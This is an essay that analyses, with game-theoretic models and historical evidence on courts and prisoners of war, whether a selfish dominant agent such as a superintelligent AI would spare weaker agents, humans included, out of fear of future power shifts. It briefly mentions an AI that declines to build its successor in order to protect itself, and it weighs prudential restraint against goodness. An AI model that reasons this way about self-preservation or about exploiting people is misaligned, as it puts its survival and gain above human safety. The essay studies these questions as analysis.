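# Would a Powerful Agent Treat Weaker Agents Well in Case Power Shifts? The Game-Theoretic Arguments and Their Limits

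## The argument and the terms it uses

The Meta-Golden Rule is the maxim that agents should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought it into discussions of artificial intelligence in a 1993 essay on machines more intelligent than people. The rule has a self-interested reading as well as a moral one. Some writers argue that even a selfish agent that dominates everyone around it has a reason to treat the weak well, because it may be unsure that it will always dominate. If they are right, the reason would hold for a superintelligent machine that cared nothing for human beings. Whether they are right is largely a question of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

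Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought the era after it could be pretty bad for people. Extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the worst, since minds of roughly human ability might survive as signal-processing components in larger minds. He told his readers to think of the ways people relate to animals. Then, in a parenthesis, he brought in the Meta-Golden Rule and credited it to I. J. Good, the British statistician who had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, but reported that most of his friends did not believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

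Vinge could not find where Good had proposed the rule. In his note on the source, he asks for help and says he clearly remembers hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s. It does not appear in Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) or in *The Chief Entities* (1980), an essay on extraterrestrials that goes back to a 1965 magazine article. It is also missing from his 1982 paper "Ethical machines", where one would most expect it. Nobody seems to have traced it since. Good may have said it but never printed it, or it may appear in an earlier version of the essay on extraterrestrials. The self-interested reading of the rule would have suited Good, who guessed in *The Chief Entities* that galactic politics would be "decided more by fear of retaliation than by ethics" until humanity reached what he called cosmic maturity.

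The rule is much older than Good. In the first century, the Roman philosopher Seneca summed up his advice in *On Master and Slave*, the forty-seventh of his letters to Lucilius: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." Part of his case is moral. Slaves, he says, come from the same stock as their masters, breathe under the same sky and die the same death. He also reminds masters that fortunes reverse, and his examples are of two different kinds.

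One is the story of Callistus, a slave whose master put him up for sale with the good-for-nothings. Callistus rose, and Seneca saw the former master standing in line at his door and being turned away while others went in. Callistus remembered how the master had treated him and retaliated once he had power. The other cases are Croesus and Hecuba, who went from royalty into captivity, and the well-born officers whom the massacres in Marius's day reduced to herding sheep or minding a cottage. These people fell into the hands of strangers or just lost their position, and nothing in the letter suggests that kindness to their own slaves would have helped them afterward. Both kinds of story show that the strong can lose their position, but a selfish agent also needs to be shown that its earlier conduct will matter once it has, and only the story of Callistus shows that.

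The astronomer Carl Sagan called the opposite policy the Tin Rule, which applies the Golden Rule to superiors and the Iron Rule to inferiors. The Iron Rule is to do as one likes to others before they can do it back. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a book on the meaning of life in a cosmological perspective, grants that the Tin Rule is fairly clever but finds the same weakness that Seneca did, that inferiors may retaliate if they ever become superiors.

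### The agents and what they do

A *dominant enforcer* is an agent that can impose its terms on all others present, while none of them can impose terms on it. A stronger agent may still exist elsewhere or arrive later. A *subordinate* is an agent that the dominant enforcer could exploit or destroy without effective resistance. A *power reversal* is a change that leaves a formerly dominant agent at the mercy of either its former subordinate, as with Callistus, or a third party, as with Croesus.

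*Restraint* means not taking from or harming a subordinate although one could, and it can be as simple as staying away. *Benevolence* goes further and serves the subordinate's own interests. The difference came up early in metalaw, the speculative study of law between intelligent species. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) recounts that the space lawyer Andrew Haley argued in 1956 that the ordinary Golden Rule could be deadly between species, since treating another creature as we would like to be treated might destroy it. Haley proposed treating others as *they* would want instead. One critic, S. W. Greenwood, replied that this would oblige an astronaut to hand over vehicle, equipment and crew to any alien who wanted them. Benevolence in the sense used here does not require such obedience, but it does require some knowledge of what is good for the subordinate, and usually some resources.

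### The premises

With these terms, the self-interested argument runs as follows.

1. The dominant enforcer cannot rule out that it will one day face a superior.
2. How that superior treats it depends on how it has treated the weak.
3. The loss it can expect to avoid by restraint is greater than what restraint costs.
4. No cheaper protection exists.
5. The agent acts on reasons of this kind.

If all five premises hold, the agent will show restraint, whatever it feels about its subordinates. All five are needed, but a writer who establishes one can easily seem to have established them all. Freitas, for example, warns that a society that destroys every alien ship it meets, and then attacks the aliens' home planet, will someday pick a fight with a civilization too strong for it. This is a good reason to believe premise 1 and to avoid attacking strangers of unknown strength, but it is no reason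 to spare a planet known to be helpless. The aggressor suffers because it attacked someone strong, and its past treatment of the weak plays no part.

Premise 4 gets less attention than it should. An agent that fears a future superior could protect itself in other ways, such as with weapons, hiding places, alliances or spare copies of itself. It might also refuse to build the superior. In 1962, Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it, and he suggested letting the machine improve itself instead. Good treated this as an engineering difficulty with an easy fix, but refusing to build a superior is also an example of protection that takes fewer resources than treating weaker agents well, at least against a superior that the agent would have had to build itself.

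Premise 5 concerns the agent's aims and reasoning. The agent must have something to lose, over a period long enough for the loss to happen, and must take a modest chance of a large loss seriously. An agent that only wants one thing done by tomorrow night has little reason to insure against a later shift in power.

### The basic inequality

Premise 3 compares two quantities, and the comparison is short enough to do in full. Measure everything as a share of the agent's resources. Let *c* be the cost of restraint, meaning whatever the agent forgoes by leaving its subordinates alone. Let *p* be the chance that it will face a superior, and *L* the loss it suffers if that superior treats it badly. Suppose the superior treats it well with probability *g* if it has shown restraint, and with probability *h* if it has not. Its expected losses are then

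- with restraint: c + p × (1 − g) × L
- without restraint: p × (1 − h) × L

Restraint pays when the first line is smaller than the second. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

**c < p × Δ × L**

where Δ (delta) stands for g − h, the difference that the agent's conduct makes to its chance of being treated well.

Suppose restraint requires the agent to give up 1% of what it has, the chance of facing a superior is 10%, and bad treatment would take half of everything it has. Then p × L is 5%, five times what the agent gives up, but restraint reduces this expected loss only to the extent that it makes good treatment more likely. If restraint raises the chance of good treatment by 10 percentage points, the agent saves 10% × 10% × 50%, or 0.5%. That is less than the 1% it gave up, so a selfish agent would go on exploiting. If restraint raises the chance by 30 points, the agent saves 1.5%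 and comes out ahead. The agent breaks even at 20 points.

So even a dominant enforcer that fears a power shift, with a high p and a very large L, has no selfish reason to spare the weak if Δ is zero.

The other premises can be put through the same sum. For premise 4, let the agent in the favourable case, with Δ at 30%, build defences that bring its chance of falling under a superior from 10% down to 2%. Restraint now saves it only 0.3%, and no longer pays. (Whether the defences are worth their own price is a separate calculation, which the agent would also do.)

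Delay has a similar effect. Economists use a *discount factor*, written δ, to measure how much a payoff next period is worth now. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the agent does not mind waiting. If the agent's yearly discount factor is 0.95 and the superior would arrive in twenty years, the saving of 1.5% is worth only about 0.54% today. Because the agent bears the loss from restraint today, the deal is worth taking only if the superior is less than about eight years away. For a very patient agent, with δ close to 1, the delay would hardly reduce the value of the saving.

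The inequality treats p and L as fixed, whatever the agent does to its subordinates. But leaving a rival alive may itself raise the chance of a power reversal. If it does, part of the disadvantage of restraint is on the right-hand side, where it is easy to overlook.

### What could make conduct matter

Nearly everything therefore depends on Δ, which is a fact about how another agent will behave. That stronger agent would need a reason to care how the weaker agent now in its power once treated a third party. The simplest reason would be a norm of *vertical reciprocity*, under which stronger agents treat each agent as it treated weaker ones. The newest statement of the idea, Van Belle's *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), comes close to assuming such a norm. It lists principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, including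 "recurprocity" (a blend of "recursive" and "reciprocity"), by which a machine that treats humans well may expect, or hope, that its own successor will treat it in a similar way. Van Belle gives this principle a high confidence rating but says there is no empirical evidence for any of the principles on his list.

Hoping that its successor will be kind should not change what a selfish agent does. To *expect* kindness, the agent needs some account of why the successor would bother, and game theorists have a strict standard for such accounts. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* meets that condition at every point the game could reach, including points the players hope never to reach, so it contains no empty threats. Suppose everyone announces that bullies will suffer when someone stronger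 turns up. If the stronger agent would then prefer to keep a defeated bully as a useful servant, the threat was empty, and a clever bully would have known it from the start. Promised rewards must meet the same standard, so a superior that has promised to be gentle with the gentle must still want to be when the time comes. This seems the most likely reason why Vinge's friends found the payoff so hard to see.

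Δ can also be more than zero because of how the agent reasons about its own choices. Philosophers distinguish several rules for ranking acts, three of which matter for this argument.

*Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they cause. On this view, Δ counts only the good treatment that restraint would cause, for example by winning a subordinate's gratitude or leaving a record that a superior will read.

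*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by what they are evidence of. Here g is the probability of good treatment given that the agent shows restraint, whatever explains the connection. Vinge had something like this in mind when he added, right after his complaint about the payoff, that if people were able to follow the rule, we might learn something about how plausible such kindness is in the universe. A person's gentleness with dogs would be a small piece of evidence about what powerful minds tend to do, even though it would not cause any future machine to be gentle. *Superrationality* develops this thought much further. It is the idea that agents who reason alike will choose alike, so that one's own choice settles or reveals theirs.

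*Updateless decision theory* ranks acts by which policy would have been best to adopt before learning one's position. Suppose a dominant enforcer becomes certain that it will never face a superior. Its p is now zero, so the causal version of the argument no longer gives it a reason for restraint. An updateless agent may still have one, because it considers which policy it would have chosen before it knew whether it would be strong or weak. "Be gentle when strong" might have been the best choice, provided that the agents who are strong in the cases where it is weak would have responded to its having that policy. This condition is premise 2 applied to positions the agent might have occupied.

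### Prudence and goodness

An agent that spares the weak because it fears a superior has a prudential reason to treat them well, but that does not make it good. It will stop, without any change of character, if the risk falls, if sparing them becomes too burdensome, or if it finds a better way to protect itself. A good agent spares the weak for their sake and would do the same if it were certain of always being the most powerful. The two may behave identically as long as sparing the weak serves the prudent agent's interests, so a subordinate could not easily tell which one it was living under.

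Writers on the subject often mix the moral argument with the prudential one. Seneca moves within a few sentences from the shared humanity of slaves to the chance that Lucilius may one day have a master, and the mixture does no harm in moral advice to a friend. Van Belle lists "recurprocity" alongside a principle that more sentient beings will be more compassionate and just. He rates his confidence in that second principle as low, partly because power corrupts and partly because a machine might become very powerful without becoming more conscious. A reader who doubts that machines will be compassionate can therefore still ask whether they would be prudent, but the appeal of one idea is not evidence for the other.

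The versions of the prudential argument differ mainly in how they fill in premise 2. In one, a subordinate later becomes the ruler and remembers how it was treated, as Callistus did. Others rely on a third party, either a stronger agent that arrives later and may itself fear someone stronger still, or one that is already watching because it runs the agent's world as a simulation. The superrational version requires only that other agents reason in the same way, so no one has to remember or watch. A related argument uses the *veil of ignorance*, which means choosing rules as if one did not know which position one will hold. It takes some care to say whether this argument still appeals to self-interest. The case of Callistus is the easiest to analyse because the agent who suffers the treatment is the one who later rewards or punishes.

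## When today's subordinate may rule tomorrow

In a case like that of Callistus, where no third party is involved, a short model can show exactly when restraint pays.

### A model of alternating power

Suppose two parties interact over a series of periods with no known end, and in each period one rules the other. The ruler can take from the subordinate, in which case the ruler gains g and the subordinate loses ℓ, or leave the subordinate alone, in which case neither gains or loses anything. (Here g is an amount, not a probability as in the basic inequality.) After each period the two swap roles with probability s. Both discount the future by a factor of δ per period.

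Suppose both parties follow the same strategy. Each leaves the other alone as long as neither has taken anything. Once either has, from then on whichever party is in power takes from the other.

A ruler who refrains under this arrangement gets zero in every period. A ruler who takes will collect g in each period in which it rules and lose ℓ in each period in which the other does. Let R be the value of that second future to a party that rules now, and S its value to a party that is now the subordinate. Then

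- R = g + δ[(1 − s)R + sS]
- S = −ℓ + δ[(1 − s)S + sR]

Adding the equations gives R + S = (g − ℓ)/(1 − δ). Subtracting one from the other gives R − S = (g + ℓ)/(1 − δ + 2δs). R is half the total of these two results. The ruler has no reason to take if R is zero or less, and rearranging that condition yields

**ℓ/g ≥ 1 + (1 − δ)/(δs)**

Suppose δ is 0.95, so the whole future is worth as much as 20 periods in the present. If the chance of a swap is 10% per period, a ruler can expect to spend about 12.1 of those 20 periods ruling and 7.9 under the other party. Ruling gets the larger share because it comes first. The ruler will therefore refrain from taking only if a period of subjection hurts at least 1.53 times as much as a period of taking helps. If the chance of a swap is only 0.1%, the ruler can expect about 19.6 periods of ruling and less than 0.4 of subjection, so the loss must be about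 53.6 times the gain.

The smallest ratio of loss to gain at which restraint holds depends on patience as well:

| Chance of a swap per period | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 6.26 | 2.01 | 1.10 |
| 0.1% | 53.6 | 11.1 | 2.00 |

A very patient ruler would keep the bargain even if it expected to rule for a thousand periods, provided that subjection harmed it twice as much as taking benefited it.

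The model's assumptions favor the argument. Taking guarantees bad treatment later and restraint guarantees good treatment, so Δ, the difference that conduct makes, is as large as possible. The threat behind the bargain is also credible. After a breakdown, each party expects the other to take no matter what, so it loses nothing by taking too, and the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. No other threat could deter more, because a party can always take when it rules and so guarantee itself at least R. Full restraint therefore fails whenever the inequality fails.

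However, whenever the inequality holds with room to spare, R is below zero, so after a breakdown even the party in power would do better by going back to restraint. Both parties would be tempted to overlook the breakdown, and a ruler who foresaw this would take first and make peace afterwards. A subordinate who wants revenge for its own sake makes a more convincing threat than one who only counts gains and losses. Callistus, for example, bore a grudge and would have been harder to win over.

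### Waste, risk and secure power

The right-hand side of the inequality is always greater than 1, so restraint fails at any level of patience if taking is a pure transfer (the loser loses exactly what the taker gains) and both parties care only about expected amounts. The same amount would pass back and forth between them, and the present ruler would always rather have it first.

So subjection has to hurt more than ruling helps. It often does, because taking is wasteful. Raiders who burn a village to get its grain destroy much more than they carry off, and a slave loses far more than a master gains. Risk aversion has the same effect even when nothing is wasted. Suppose each party has 50 units, and the ruler can take 40 of the other's. The loss and gain are equal in units, but if each party cares about proportional changes, as people roughly do with income, falling from 50 to 10 hurts about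 2.7 times as much as rising from 50 to 90 helps. At δ = 0.95, restraint then holds if the chance of a swap is at least about 3% per period.

In the ruler's calculation, ℓ is what the ruler itself would lose as a subordinate. The model assumes this equals what the present subordinate loses, but in reality the two can differ. A ruler with a safe place to retire to may have little to fear from losing power. If so, its subordinates' suffering gives it no selfish reason to stop mistreating them.

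As power becomes more secure, the ratio required for restraint grows without limit. At s = 0, no ratio is enough, because a ruler who can never lose its position gains g in every period and suffers no loss in return. Even if its subordinate kept the bargain perfectly when their roles were reversed, that gives the ruler a reason to refrain only if the roles can change again.

This problem also affects how a ruler behaves before it loses power. Suppose that power will change hands once, and that the new ruler will then keep it forever. The new ruler will take what it can, however the old ruler behaved, because no one can punish it later. The old ruler foresees this, so it has no reason to hold back now, however likely the reversal is. It has a reason only if its successor will also fear losing power, or will act from resentment or gratitude as people do.

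Like the basic inequality, the model takes the chance of a reversal as given. But a real ruler can often lower that chance, in the extreme case by destroying the subordinate.

### Parties that alternate in office

Democracies with two large parties resemble the model fairly closely. *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-Party System as a Repeated Game* (Alesina, 1987) considers two parties that disagree about inflation and unemployment. If each does as it likes in office, the economy swings with every change of government. Because the parties face each other repeatedly, concern for reputation can reduce these swings.

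Alesina (1988), in *Credibility and Policy Convergence in a Two-Party System with Rational Voters*, applied similar reasoning to election promises. A candidate who promises moderation to win votes has no reason to keep the promise once in office, and sensible voters know it. Each party carries out the policy it likes best if the repeated elections have a known end, but the parties can sustain a compromise if they don't, because a party that abandons it gives its rival reason to do the same.

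The simple model shows how much room there is for such a compromise. Suppose policy lies on a line from 0 to 1, with the parties' favourite policies at the two ends, and each party's dissatisfaction is the square of its distance from the policy in force. At the midpoint, each party's dissatisfaction is 1/4. A ruling party that moves policy to its own end gains 1/4, while its rival loses 3/4, so the ratio of loss to gain is 3. If a party has a 40% chance of losing each election and a discount factor of 0.8 per term, restraint requires a ratio of only about 1.63. These numbers are made up but not extreme, so the argument seems to suit normal party politics, where power changes hands often and rivals expect to return.

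Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lecture 12*, notes that greater disagreement between parties may help force one of them to adopt the policies voters want. A party that dreads its rival's programme has more to lose from a breakdown.

Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, dropped the assumption that a party is simply in or out of power. Two parties share a fixed pie in each period, and the one in power decides how to divide it. Their political strength follows a Markov process, in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. A party with a huge majority can expect to stay in power longer than one that is barely holding power.

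*The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the published version, reports that in the efficient equilibrium the ruling party's share depends both on its current strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last came to power. A party at its peak needs a large share to make the bargain worth keeping. When its strength declines, it can hold on to that share for a while, because risk-averse parties prefer steady shares. The ruling party therefore shows the subordinate party some restraint, but the amount depends on how secure the ruling party has been.

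The same work finds that supermajority rules, which are meant to constrain the powerful, can reduce compromise. One possible reason, in terms of the simple model, is that a party able to win a supermajority is probably secure, with a low s, and so has less reason to be generous.

Evidence from the US House of Representatives suggests that politicians do not compromise in this way. Lee, Moretti and Butler, in *Credibility and Policy Convergence*, used close elections as a natural experiment. A party that narrowly wins a seat is in a stronger position there at the next election than one that narrowly loses, although the districts are otherwise alike. If candidates compromised, this extra strength should pull both parties' positions toward the stronger side. The voting records better fitted complete divergence, in which winners vote as their own party would wish. This is only an indirect test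 of Alesina's theory, because a single representative cannot strike a bargain for a whole party, but it does show that regular changes of power do not produce moderation by themselves.

### Courts as insurance

An independent court can stop a government from mistreating people who are out of office. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, argued that those with political power tolerate such a court because competing parties use it to enforce mutual restraint. His conditions correspond closely to the model's terms. The parties must compete closely enough (a high s), look far enough ahead (a high δ) and dislike risk (which raises ℓ relative to g). The court's rulings must also be moderate, which limits what the governing party gives up by obeying them. A preliminary statistical test supported his account.

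Ginsburg (2003), in *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, described judicial review as insurance for politicians who expect to lose elections, and used this idea to explain the constitutional courts of Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia. Politicians arrange some of this insurance while writing a constitution, when nobody knows who will win under it. A sitting ruler, by contrast, has already won and must still be willing to leave the court alone.

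In postwar Italy, each side valued a constitutional court when it expected to need protection and lost interest when it did not. In the assembly that wrote the constitution, the Communists and Socialists opposed the court as contrary to popular sovereignty, while the Christian Democrats wanted one. Then the Christian Democrats won the 1948 election, and the court did not start work until 1956. The left, now in opposition, became its champion.

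Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, tested the theory by comparing court designs in Eastern Europe with the strength of the largest party. Where no party dominates the legislature, politicians have more reason to fear losing, so they should design stronger courts. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014), in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, later tested rival theories with data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, and no general evidence for the influence of ideas, federalism or the spread of international norms.

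For independent courts to serve as insurance, they must also protect leaders who have left office. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, tested this using data on what happened to leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2004. He found that leaders in countries with independent courts were significantly more likely to go unpunished. This is consistent with the theory, although countries with peaceful politics may simply have both independent courts and a habit of leaving former leaders alone.

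The insurance theory does less well outside established democracies. Aydın's *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* covers 97 democracies and finds that political competition goes with more independent courts in advanced democracies but less independent ones in developing democracies. Popova's *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies* compares Ukraine and Russia in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when politics was becoming more competitive in Ukraine and less so in Russia. Under the insurance theory, Ukraine's rulers should have been the ones to protect the courts. Popova argues that intense competition in new democracies has the opposite effect, because rulers who may lose office have more reason to put pressure on judges.

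Both responses make sense for a selfish ruler. A ruler who cannot change the odds of losing office has a reason to make losing less painful. If the courts can help the ruler win, or disqualify opponents, the ruler may do better by controlling them. The alternating-power model leaves out the option of controlling the courts, so it describes established democracies better than new ones. Using data on about 145 countries over 40 years, Gibler, Randazzo and Reid similarly conclude in *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence* that insurance is not an adequate explanation until a state has become democratic. *The Case for Independent Courts* (2024) is more favorable to the theory and extends it to autocracies, on the ground that an independent judiciary can also protect their leaders after they leave office.

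Even the favourable results can be read in other ways. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* presents a model in which competition strengthens courts by leaving legislatures too divided to stop them. This happens whatever the chance that the government will lose power, so politicians' prudence plays no part. In the paper's sample of democracies, courts were more independent in practice where the legislature was more fragmented or seats changed hands more often. Stephenson (2003), in *Court of Public Opinion*, offers another explanation, in which voters force the government to give up power to the courts. Epperly, in *(Re)examining the insurance model of judicial independence across democracies*, repeated an earlier worldwide test and showed that the results depend on how one defines democracy.

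The research moderately supports the claim that politicians who expect to take turns in power will protect each other. It provides much less evidence about how they will treat people who will never hold office. A governing party that fears ending up in opposition has a reason to protect the rights of opposition politicians. But if it can do so without also protecting a powerless minority, the insurance theory gives it no reason to protect that minority.

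### Prisoners and the laws of war

A soldier has complete power over his prisoner, but the enemy may be holding some of the soldier's comrades. When both sides hold prisoners, each can retaliate quickly, without waiting for their roles to switch. If self-interest can restrain the powerful in any situation, it should do so in this one.

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, argued that states comply because of reciprocity, and that treaties help because they make clear what each side can expect. He described the data in more detail in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). He and a team of assistants rated how each state treated each of its enemies in the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, with separate ratings for areas such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners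 in the First World War counts as one case. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

The two sides' conduct tended to match. In 580 of 1,066 paired observations, both sides complied at the same level, and in more than 90% they were within one level of each other. After one side first broke a rule, the chance that the other would break it within five days was almost five in six. Reciprocal responses were 28% to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

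This is good evidence that belligerents respond to each other, but some of the matching may not be retaliation. Intense fighting may make both armies more brutal, regardless of what the other does. Morrow used statistical methods to separate each side's influence on the other, and accounted for the war's intensity. However, his ratings cover each war as a whole, so they cannot show which atrocities were committed in response to which.

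Of the eight areas in the main analysis, the treatment of prisoners had the second-worst record, after the treatment of civilians, and chemical weapons had the best. Morrow's explanation is that soldiers can use gas only if commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a man who is trying to surrender. Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, notes that prisoners are most likely to be killed between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area behind the lines. Much of what happens in that time is out of commanders' sight. Governments, too, often cannot see how prisoners are treated in the enemy's camps. Japan kept the Red Cross away from American and Commonwealth prisoners in the first months of the Pacific war, and their governments took months or years to learn how bad conditions were.

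Permanent retaliation, the strategy in the simple model, could not work amid such confusion. If accidents or undisciplined soldiers produced an apparent violation in one period out of twenty, restraint would end after twenty periods on average. Morrow argues that states should ignore small violations and respond to large ones with disproportionate force. That makes the bargain more durable, but it also allows a good deal of abuse.

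For a dominant enforcer, the most relevant cases are those in which the victim cannot hit back. Morrow examined seventeen cases in which one side was the first to commit serious violations, early in a war, although his statistical model predicted that it would probably commit none. He judged that in at least eleven of them, breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated. Italy bombed Ethiopian civilians when Ethiopia had too few aircraft to reply, and Japan used poison gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

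The overall statistics support the model less clearly. If security makes rulers worse, stronger states should behave worse than weaker ones. They did commit somewhat more violations when they had not ratified the relevant treaty, but Morrow found no visible difference when both sides had, and concluded that relative power has no substantial effect. His theory also predicted that when a first violation comes late in a war, the side close to victory is more likely to commit it, because a winner need not fear retaliation. He found nine serious cases of late first violations. The violator was not clearly winning in any of them, and the two sides were about even in five. Nine cases are too few to settle much, but they do not support the model.

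The treatment of prisoners in the Second World War seems to fit it much better. According to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, about 4% of the Western soldiers in German camps died, compared with 57% of the Soviet soldiers, or more than three million people. Morrow points out that Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners and that the Soviet Union had not. Germany also expected a quick victory in the east, which would have left nobody to retaliate. But the Nazis regarded the Soviet peoples as racially inferior and wanted their land, and either could explain much of the difference without any calculation about reprisals.

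The political scientist Geoffrey Wallace tried to separate such explanations using data on prisoners in 79 wars between states from 1898 to 2003. States whose own soldiers suffered severe abuse were more than twice as likely to severely abuse prisoners in return. Treatment tended to be better when both sides held prisoners and could therefore retaliate, but this effect was not quite statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. A state's share of the belligerents' total power made no clear difference. A war to annex territory roughly tripled the chance of severe abuse. Wallace told Rutgers Today that current and former soldiers are often the greatest danger to a conqueror's hold on new land, so in these wars the chance that captives will regain power is a reason to kill them.

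Wallace also found that democracies were about half as likely as autocracies to commit the worst abuses. He attributes this less to tolerance or respect for rights than to fear of retaliation, since democratic leaders must answer to the public for what happens to their own troops. If he is right, much of what looks like goodness is prudence, which would explain why the restraint weakens in irregular wars, where he thinks fear of retaliation matters less. Allied treatment of German prisoners also got worse at the end of the war in Europe, once Germany could no longer retaliate, although shortages were partly to blame.

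People can mistreat those in their power even when a reversal is certain and close. At noon on August 15, 1945, a group of Japanese officers in Fukuoka heard the emperor announce Japan's surrender. American bombers had destroyed 22% of the city's buildings that June. After the broadcast, the officers took seventeen captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. They knew the Americans would soon be in charge, and they had nothing to gain by killing prisoners. In 1948 a war crimes commission convicted Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who had led the group, and 24 other officers of these and other murders. It sentenced nine of them to death, but General Douglas MacArthur later commuted the sentences, reducing Sato's to hard labour for life.

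## When someone stronger may come later

Callistus could turn his old master away because he had risen above him. Most subordinates never rise that far, and a dominant enforcer may be right to think that none of its subordinates will. But it may still meet a stranger stronger than itself. That possibility gives it a reason for restraint only if the stranger will care how it treated others.

### The chain model

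In this thought experiment, each civilization in a line is far stronger than the one before. B discovers A, later C discovers B, then D discovers C, and so on. At each meeting, the stronger civilization alone decides what happens. If it shows restraint, both get a payoff of 2. If it takes what it wants, it gets 3 and the weaker one gets 0. Restraint therefore leaves the stronger civilization 1 worse off and the weaker one 2 better off, and the weaker one can never return the favour.

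A civilization in the middle of the line has two such meetings, first as the stronger party and then as the weaker. Its total is 3 if every civilization takes (3, then 0) and 4 if every civilization shows restraint (2 each time). The weakest civilization also prefers universal restraint. Only the strongest, if there is one, would prefer that everyone take.

Universal selfishness is still an equilibrium. If C will take from B no matter how B treated A, B loses 1 by sparing A and gains nothing. Vertical reciprocity can also be an equilibrium. If C will treat B as B treated A, B gives up 1 now by sparing A and secures 2 later.

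B does not know for certain that C will come, or how C will behave. Putting c = 1 and L = 2 into the basic inequality gives the condition for restraint:

**p × Δ ≥ 1/2**

B is indifferent when p × Δ is exactly 1/2. If B is certain to meet a superior, its conduct must raise its chance of good treatment by at least 50 percentage points. If the chance of meeting one is 70%, the increase must be about 71 points. If that chance is below 50%, even a perfectly reliable norm is not enough. The threshold is the ratio of c to L, so it would be lower if B gave up less by sparing A. If B gave up only 0.1, p × Δ would have to reach only 1/20.

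Δ combines several uncertainties. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the newcomer follows the norm and a 70% chance that it finds out what happened to A. Then Δ is 56%, and B has a reason for restraint only if it is at least 89% sure of meeting a superior. A newcomer that treats everyone the same, whether cruelly or kindly, adds nothing to Δ.

Agents won't necessarily end up in the better of the two equilibria just because nearly all of them would gain from it, though some advocates of vertical reciprocity expect this. Even if B is sure to meet a superior who knows its whole record, restraint benefits B only if at least half of such superiors follow the norm. When fewer do, the norm's followers do worse than everyone else, so it cannot spread from a small group. A civilization that has never met a superior also has little evidence about which equilibrium it is in.

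### What the newcomer has to know

The simplest version of the norm, in which each civilization copies what the weaker one did, is not subgame-perfect. Suppose B has taken from A. C is now supposed to take from B, but D would see this and take from C in turn. If C expects to meet D, taking from B would gain it 1 now and lose it 2 later, so it prefers to spare B. B can predict this, so the norm doesn't deter it from taking from A.

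The norm therefore has to excuse civilizations that take only from offenders. Under such a norm, a civilization is in good standing as long as it has spared everyone else in good standing, and it may treat offenders as it likes. C can take from an offending B without losing its own standing, and it profits by doing so, which makes the threat credible. The reward for good conduct is harder to explain, since C gives up 1 by sparing a well-behaved B. A selfish C will do that only if it expects to meet a D.

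With this repair, agents need much more information to follow the norm. D needs to know whether B deserved what C did to it, which depends on what B did to A. If A had taken from someone weaker, D needs to know that too, and so on back to the start of the line.

Economists have studied the same structure with generations in place of civilizations. In the standard example, people earn an income when young and nothing when old. The young can support the old, who will never repay them. Selfish young people may do so anyway if the next generation will support only those who supported their elders. *Cooperation in Organizations through Self-Commitment Actions* (Lancia and Russo, 2016) credits Peter Hammond's 1975 essay *Charity: Altruism or Cooperative Egoism?* with starting a large literature on this kind of cooperation. In that literature, a chain of rewards and penalties across generations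 keeps selfish people cooperating.

Cremer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) applies the idea to firms and other bodies that outlive their members. People who will one day retire cooperate more in such an organization than they would in a single encounter, and it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Kandori's *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992) proves a much more general result, that almost any mutually beneficial outcome is possible if the players live and overlap for long enough. Punishing an offender can leave the punishers worse off, so in Kandori's construction they are rewarded after the offender has died.

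These results show that vertical reciprocity is a coherent arrangement among selfish agents, but the overlap between them matters. Colleagues who work together for years can see how the older ones behave, while C may arrive too late to see how B treated A.

Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on what people know about the past are enough to stop transfers between generations, unless people choose partly at random. The same reasoning applies to the chain. Suppose each civilization can see only the last three acts. E can't see the oldest act that D can see, so E can't reward or punish D for its response to that act, and D has no reason to respond to it. In effect, D looks only at the last two acts, and so does every other civilization. The same reasoning then rules out responding to the older of those two acts, and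 finally to the last one. Since no civilization responds to past acts, every civilization takes. The result is the same if they can see a hundred acts or a million, as long as each newcomer can see only a fixed number of past acts.

In theory, random choice can avoid this problem. If each newcomer is exactly indifferent between taking and sparing, it can choose how often to do each based on the record. Bhaskar showed that these equilibria are not robust to small random differences in what people want. Yoon's *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* (2001) likewise shows that cooperation fails in certain classes of games when new entrants see only recent history.

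Newcomers could ask about the past instead. Lancia and Russo cite work showing that messages can make up for missing memory, but the agents in that work are also altruistic. A selfish B has reason to lie about A, and may have destroyed the only witness. It could also stage good treatment for visitors. Even an honest record may be unclear. Where people can observe each other's contributions only imperfectly, Lancia and Russo find that the best arrangement sometimes forgives a bad result. This forgiveness lowers Δ. If C lets off half of the offenders it meets, B's conduct makes only half as much difference.

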